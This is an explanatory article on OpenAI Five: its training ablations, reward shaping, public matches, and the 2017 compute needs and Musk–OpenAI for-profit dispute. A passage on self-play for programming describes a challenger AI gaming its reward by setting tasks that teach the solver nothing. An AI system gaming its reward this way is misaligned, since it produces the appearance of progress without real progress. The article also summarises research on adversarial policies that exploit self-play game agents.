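| Eight times as much data in each update, from eight times as many machines | About 2.5 times as fast to TrueSkill 175 |
| Data from a network about eight versions old | Much slower |
| Using each piece of data two or three times | Up to twice as slow |
| Using each piece of data about six times | Apparently stuck below TrueSkill 75 |
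| Different levels of team spirit | 0 was best at the very start, and about 0.5 by TrueSkill 150 |
| No lane assignments | Little difference |

These runs lasted about a week, used about an eighth of Rerun's machines and covered only early training. The team ran most settings once, but four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so the large effects are probably real.

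In the first row, eight times the machines made training only 2.5 times as fast, so the larger system used about three times as much computation to reach the same skill. But Berner and colleagues estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batches, and perhaps longer, because the benefit of larger batches seemed to increase as the agent improved.

The results for old and reused data are more surprising. Data eight versions old was only a few minutes old, in a run that lasted months. The agent that used its data six times ended up worse than the scripted bot, which had a rating of about 100. Berner and colleagues concluded that the quality of the data mattered even more than the amount of computation. "Scale" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what OpenAI achieved, because additional machines helped only if the system delivered fresh games to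 the learning algorithm almost immediately.

The team spirit result supports OpenAI's decision to start with mostly individual rewards. Berner and colleagues expected fully shared rewards to be best later in training, but they did not test this. Rerun overtook the original agent before its team spirit rose above 0.8.

Lane assignments, one of OpenAI's methods for helping the bots explore, turned out to be nearly useless, at least early in training. Other kinds of randomisation may still have helped. The test also measured skill only in games between programs, so a TrueSkill rating might not reflect any benefit against people, which is where randomisation had mainly helped in 2017.

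None of this gave OpenAI a formula for how much better an agent would get with more computing. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, looked for one in several environments, including one-on-one Dota 2. They trained LSTMs with sizes from 8 to 4,096 and defined an agent's performance, I, as the least computation that any size of network would need to play that well. Their results roughly followed this equation:

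I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the amount of practice, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first term on the right is large when the network is too small, and the second is large when it has had too little practice. Reducing one term helps little if the other is much larger. For Dota, the best network size grew as the computation to the power of 0.76. With ten times the computation, the network should be almost six times as large and get less than twice as much practice. Hilton and colleagues considered these exponents uncertain, partly because the right learning rate depends on the length of the run.

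Such predictions were still unusual years later. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) that reinforcement learning still lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling. They found scaling laws for two other games that accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more computation.

### What self-play did not supply

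OpenAI Five learned its tactics from self-play, but people decided what it should be rewarded for, which items it should buy and how its courier should behave. Some of the knowledge behind those decisions came from outside OpenAI. Berner and colleagues thank Michael Cohen, who writes as Torte de Lini, for Dota guides and item builds.

The shaped reward was a good but imperfect substitute for winning. While investigating a failed surgery, a member of the team found that the network played better with 128 of its parameters set to zero, winning about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Random changes to the same parameters always made it worse. The team believed that training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate without raising the shaped reward, but they could not explain why zero in particular worked.

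Self-play also needed a huge number of games. By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI acknowledged that this much experience could be impractical outside a game or simulation, and said reducing it was one of the next challenges for the field.

After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training the bots with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the bots reached about 5k MMR, or the 95th percentile. They were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by the following April. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better-matched opponents or more training time.

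### Rewarding only victory

In one of two experiments on how much the shaped reward mattered, OpenAI trained a 1v1 bot that got a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway, but it reached a TrueSkill of 70, the level of a semi-professional. The best 1v1 bot, which had a shaped reward, reached 90. The comparison is biased against the simpler reward, because the bot that used it trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, less than a tenth of what the main system had.

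The second experiment used the five-player game. The team gave the agent a horizon of an hour, so that the final result could still influence how it learned to play the opening. The agent reached a rating of 155, far above the scripted bot's 100 but far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. These ratings are on a different scale from those for the 1v1 bots. The agent played the early game poorly but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end, when its actions were closest to the reward. Berner and colleagues were surprised that it played so well.

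In both games, an agent could learn to play reasonably well without being rewarded for gold or kills. The shaped reward greatly reduced the amount of training needed. Neither experiment shows whether an agent rewarded only for winning would have caught up with enough training, because OpenAI didn't train one at full scale.

A later project did so for Generals.io, a smaller strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid, partly hidden from each other, and try to capture the opposing general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that was trained with PPO, rewarded only for winning, and played only against its current self. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

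In a direct comparison by Straka and colleagues, agents with a shaped reward led those rewarded only for winning by 150 Elo points after a day of training and by 90 after two days, which fits the idea that shaping mostly saves time. But the win-only agent needed a different kind of help, because random play almost never captured a general at first. The team started the two generals close together and moved them apart as the agent improved. The game is also much simpler than Dota, with one player on each side and games of about 730 turns.

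### The public games

The OG match could not show whether the bots had weaknesses like those of the 1v1 bot, which visitors had beaten by using unusual items and leading creeps around in a trail. OpenAI therefore let anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event it called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, of which the bots lost 42 and won 99.4%.

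The players abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, some of them right after a bad draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins for the bots because OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, though a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding the abandoned games makes little difference, since the bots won 4,075 of the remaining 4,117, or 99.0%.

Who was playing matters more. The average team played only two or three games, and most were presumably far weaker than OG. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that people first won after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who took 45 minutes to win. The players who beat the bots had an average MMR of 6,500, well above the 99th percentile.

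The 29 teams that won at least one game won 24% of the games they played. That figure overstates their skill, because it leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team had ten of the 42 human wins. A team with a 1% chance in each game would essentially never win ten, so this one must have been exceptionally good or have found something that worked repeatedly.

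Brockman told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue the bots' weaknesses, but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that beats hand-written bots. The numbers support him. In 2017, visitors had won at least 50 prizes in a little over 1,000 games against the 1v1 bot. Some of the difference between the 1v1 and five-player results may be due to the format, since a trick is harder to carry out when five people have to cooperate on it for half an hour.

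But Arena lasted just over three days, and OpenAI then retired the bots from competition. Nobody had the chance to practise against them for hundreds of games, as one professional had against the 1v1 bot.

Arena also let people play alongside the bots. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, so OpenAI was surprised that the bots could cooperate with humans. Testers said they felt supported and enjoyed the games. The presenter Sheever thought her bot teammate had sacrificed itself for her. OpenAI gave no figures for how well these mixed teams played, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the results of the competitive games.

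### Attacks on other self-play programs

Researchers have since found a more thorough way to look for weaknesses. They freeze a trained program so that it cannot adapt, then train a second one solely to beat it, over as many games as necessary.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacking programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play and is far stronger than any human. The attackers were not good at Go in general, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help, and it also worked on other strong Go programs.

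KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. The best-known attack involves a ring-shaped group of stones, and a new version of it still won 65% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo. Another won 56% against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. The paper concludes that the extra training made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness.

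Berner and colleagues report no attack of this kind on OpenAI Five. If Go players had been given three days with KataGo in 2021, they would probably have lost almost every game and concluded that it had no easy exploits. OpenAI Five's 99% win rate against the public therefore doesn't rule out a reliable way to beat it. Dota might be harder to exploit than Go because OpenAI trained its bots with varied heroes and items, but it also has far more strange situations to try.

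Practice against a wider range of opponents seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against several fighting-game agents and found that agents trained against a population of opponents were generally harder to exploit. People could still beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a small card-game study, found that agents can look weak in self-play but strong against outside opponents. One group of agents kept playing fixed opponents in more than half of its later training games. These agents did better than any others against four outside opponents, including two language models, but finished near the bottom in games among the trained agents. This is a reason to be cautious about Rerun's 98% win rate, which came entirely from games against OpenAI Five, a closely related program. Nobody measured whether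 Rerun was also better than OpenAI Five at beating people.

### Self-play after Dota

Later systems needed far less computing, though they played simpler games. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Ataraxos learned from scratch through self-play for a few thousand dollars. Unlike OpenAI Five, it searches before it moves, using a separate network to predict the hidden pieces.

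The Generals.io agent became the best player on the public ladder without practicing against old versions of itself, which raises the question of whether OpenAI Five needed to. The Generals.io agent did have a partial substitute, because in matches against people it used an average of its parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues suspect that this preserved some skill against styles of play it no longer met. The agent still lost about 30% of its games against the top group of human players.

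Berner and colleagues guessed that their methods could solve any continuous game between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run at once. Many problems don't meet these conditions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) examines a kind of self-play for programming in which a challenger sets tasks for a solver and gets the most reward when the solver succeeds rarely but not never. In Dota, an agent can beat its copy only by playing better, and the copy then learns from the defeat. In the programming setup, a clever enough challenger can keep the solver's success rate at the most rewarding level with tasks that teach the solver nothing, and progress stops. The paper recommends tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting the amount of self-play.

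## What did the Dota project change at OpenAI?

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI was using up its computing budget faster than planned, and its founders were wondering how a non-profit could pay for more computing. Many of their emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in February 2018, later sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit. OpenAI chose to publish emails that supported its defence, and GeekWire describes the court exhibits it read as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

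### The need for more computers

OpenAI trained the 1v1 bot on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under a 2016 deal that gave OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for a graphics processor with a list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal. In 2017 a Microsoft manager calculated that OpenAI would use up the three-year allowance in half the time.

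Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk how much computing power the Dota project needed in an email of 12 June 2017 that OpenAI (2024) published. The bot had only just started to beat a tester who was better than 15% of players. Every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with very small networks and only one hero on each side. Sutskever expected experiments on the five-player game to be at least ten times larger, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

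He reasoned that researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of machines in one experiment, so a laboratory with few machines could no longer compete. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and reported that adding machines to a Dota experiment improved the results. Brockman made the same point about Rapid, the Dota training system, in his 2019 essay, and the email is good evidence that this was not just hindsight.

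On 12 July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan titled "The business of building AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at nearly any mental task. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he believed less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough.

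The plan cited Dota as a project that would have impressive results "for the current level of compute", and reported that the bot had beaten its best tester. But much of its argument was about competitors. Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI laboratory had about 100,000 GPUs, and pointed to recent work at Google and Facebook that had used far more computing than usual. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had discovered through its progress on Dota that it needed far more computing. The June email supports this, but the July plan suggests that Google's lead mattered at least as much.

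Sutskever was also asking for money, and his updates were optimistic. In June he promised to solve the one-on-one game in a month, but it took two. On 20 July he told Musk that the bot was no longer exploitable. Three weeks later, visitors to The International beat it at least 50 times.

### Musk's call to Microsoft

In June 2017, Musk phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for more computing power for the Dota project. GeekWire reports that he asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. Musk told his colleagues afterwards that Nadella would discuss it with his cloud team and that there was "a good chance they will do it."

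Musk's lawyers later made a stronger claim than Musk did in his own email. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* quotes the facts they asked the court to accept, including that "Nadella agreed." The final training system for the 1v1 bot had 256 GPUs, so OpenAI clearly did not use anything like 10,000 new servers for it. Musk may have got the team some extra capacity, but the large discount in the emails came from the 2016 deal, before his call.

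Nadella congratulated OpenAI's founders on the day the bot beat Dendi. Musk thanked him and promised to "make sure people know about Microsoft's help." Later that month, Altman asked Nadella to support the five-player project. Altman thought it would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, and predicted that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI."

At $1.15 an hour per GPU, Altman's $300 million would pay for about 30,000 GPUs for a year. In June 2018, OpenAI Five's system had 256. A Google employee guessed that such a system would cost $2,500 an hour, and at that rate $300 million would have kept it running for nearly 14 years. The system grew later, and Altman may have wanted room for other experiments, but he seems to have greatly overestimated what the five-player game would need.

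Microsoft turned Altman down. Jason Zander, one of its executives, calculated that the deal would lose about $150 million and called it a "non-starter". PC Gamer reports that Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, and offered to share OpenAI's technology. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the $35–50 million in computing that OpenAI wanted.

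Some people at Microsoft also disliked the idea of the project. Zander wrote that the company's publicity staff thought Nadella opposed promoting "machines beating humans". Others at Microsoft guessed at OpenAI's motives from the outside. In January 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, suspected that OpenAI wanted to show how AI could "crush humans" because Musk wanted people to worry about AI. His colleague Harry Shum thought Altman might be imitating DeepMind.

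OpenAI used Google's computing instead for the five-player project, OpenAI Five. PC Gamer credits Microsoft, but GeekWire's account makes this unlikely for the system of June 2018. According to GeekWire's trial report, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that OpenAI had left Azure for Google by the time it was discussing its commercial plans with Microsoft in 2018.

By December 2018 Altman was arranging a move back to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Nadella said in a deposition that OpenAI's work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, had persuaded him and Scott, so Dota does not seem to have been the reason. Scott had also become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models.

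### The "triggering event"

OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company a month before the Dendi match. On 13 July 2017, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, about a meeting he had just had with Musk. They had agreed to announce the bot around the time of The International, and Musk had suggested a match against the best player from the winning team. Musk had also told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs.

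They had also discussed merging with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips, and this had led to a conversation about OpenAI's structure. By Brockman's account, Musk said a non-profit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, after Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans, Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018.

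At 9:17 p.m. on 11 August, the day of the Dendi match, Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman to ask for a meeting the next afternoon. He wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

Musk did use those words, but the published part of the email does not mention Dota. Its opening is blacked out, and the connection to Dota comes from OpenAI's commentary. That connection is probably right, since the bot had just won on the main stage and the published emails contain no other obvious trigger. But the founders already had a plan by then, so the win probably affected when they acted on it more than whether they did.

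They negotiated for the next six weeks. Local News Matters reports that one proposal from Brockman and Sutskever would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares and the two of them 11% each. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever objected that he could end up with absolute control over AGI. Musk ended the talks the same day and said he would stop funding OpenAI unless the two men committed to staying.

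Brockman hoped that more results would help OpenAI raise money elsewhere. In private notes from 6 November, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he wrote that it would need at most $150 million for 2018 and gave the hypothesis "after robot hand and 5v5, totally diff world". He seems to have meant that investors or donors would be more willing to fund OpenAI once it had succeeded with the five-on-five game and with a robot hand it was developing.

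In January 2018 he told Musk that Dota and AlphaGo had shown self-play to be a credible path for OpenAI's software. He also named the 1v1 bot and DeepMind's AlphaZero as the two major demonstrations of working AI systems in the previous five years. This was generous to the 1v1 bot, which played only one hero in one lane. He did not persuade Musk, who had written earlier that day that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Musk left the board the next month.

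On 23 April 2018, Zilis told Musk in an email that the five-player bots' rapid improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. The email, quoted by PC Gamer, passed on what Altman had told her. The bots were not yet very good at Dota. OpenAI Five first beat the scripted bot with its version of that same date, and it had not yet beaten a human team.

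In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI planned to finish the project with a last tournament in early 2019. It would play an unrestricted game against any professional team that wanted to compete for a large cash prize, and then "call model-free RL complete". In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions work without learning to predict how the game will respond to them. Some of the team would go back to one-on-one Dota with a method that did make such predictions. The match against OG took place in April 2019, but the game was still restricted to 17 heroes.

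OpenAI had created its for-profit company the month before. The non-profit controlled the new company, which could take money from investors but limited their returns. The change came a year and a half after the talks with Musk had failed, so the 2017 win did not lead directly to it. OpenAI still had the need for computing power that Dota had helped to reveal, although by 2019 it was also making fast progress on language.

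### The lawsuit

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep OpenAI a non-profit. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He testified that he had not opposed a for-profit arm as such, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said investors' profits would have been limited and the for-profit would have closed once OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI.

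OpenAI presented the "triggering event" email as part of its evidence that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that Musk had joined many discussions about creating one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

The emails fit much of what both sides said. They show that in 2017 Musk was willing to replace the non-profit with a for-profit or add one alongside it, as OpenAI argued. But he could have wanted a for-profit then and still objected to the one OpenAI created without him.

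Microsoft was also a defendant, and the emails about the Dendi match helped its case. The American Bazaar reports that Nadella cited Musk's thanks and said Musk had never complained to him about the partnership. According to Quartz (2026), Nadella also denied that Microsoft's early discounts were charity, saying the company had expected promotional benefits in return. The 2017 emails support him on this, since Zander was willing to accept a loss that Microsoft could reasonably treat as a marketing expense.

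Brockman testified that by the autumn of 2017 the founders had concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough money for the computing they needed. The emails from that July largely support this. Piedmont Exedra reports that he also described an August meeting at which Musk became so angry that Brockman feared Musk would hit him, though he was recalling it nearly nine years later. Both men had strong reasons to remember 2017 in a way that suited them, because Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion and Musk had founded a competitor, xAI.

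On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether he had been deceived, as PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* points out. Musk said he would appeal.

### Rapid and the robot hand

The Dota training system was also useful for robots. In June 2017, OpenAI planned to train a robot hand with a different algorithm, HER. Sutskever told Musk that within six months the hand would do at least one of three tricks: solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen, or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls.

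In July 2018, OpenAI unveiled a robotic hand that could turn a block to show any requested side. OpenAI had trained it with PPO and Rapid, the same algorithm and software it used for OpenAI Five. The hand practised in simulation on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, gaining about 100 years of experience in 50 hours. The team varied the block's weight, the friction between block and fingers, and other conditions in the simulation so that the policy would still work on a real hand. Randomisation had similarly helped the 1v1 bot play against people.

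In October 2019, OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's cube, using the same reinforcement learning code as the Dota bots. It succeeded about 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest ones. A separate program computed which faces to turn, so the neural network only had to learn how to turn them.

This is good evidence that Rapid was more than a tool for playing Dota. The hand had no opponent, and its policy had to work in the physical world. But training the policy depended on a simulator that could provide years of practice in a few days, and many real tasks have no such simulator.

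### Where the team went

Brockman became OpenAI's president. Pachocki was its head of research by November 2023, when the board fired Altman. Brockman, Pachocki and Sidor resigned that day and returned after Altman got his job back. Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024.

Several members of the Dota team moved to language models and held leading roles on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's published credits list Pachocki as overall lead for the main training run, Sidor as deputy lead for optimisation and Brockman as lead for infrastructure. Christopher Berner, the first author of the Dota paper, led the work on supercomputing. Their Dota experience was probably useful for GPT-4, because the team had practised keeping a very large training run going for ten months and finding bugs that slightly impaired learning. OpenAI might still have built large language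 models without the Dota project, since other laboratories did.

The founders' expectations about self-play held up less well. In a June 2017 email, Sutskever called it "magical" and a key path to AGI, but GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting the next word in text that people had written. The email's lesson about large experiments applied much more directly to GPT-4.
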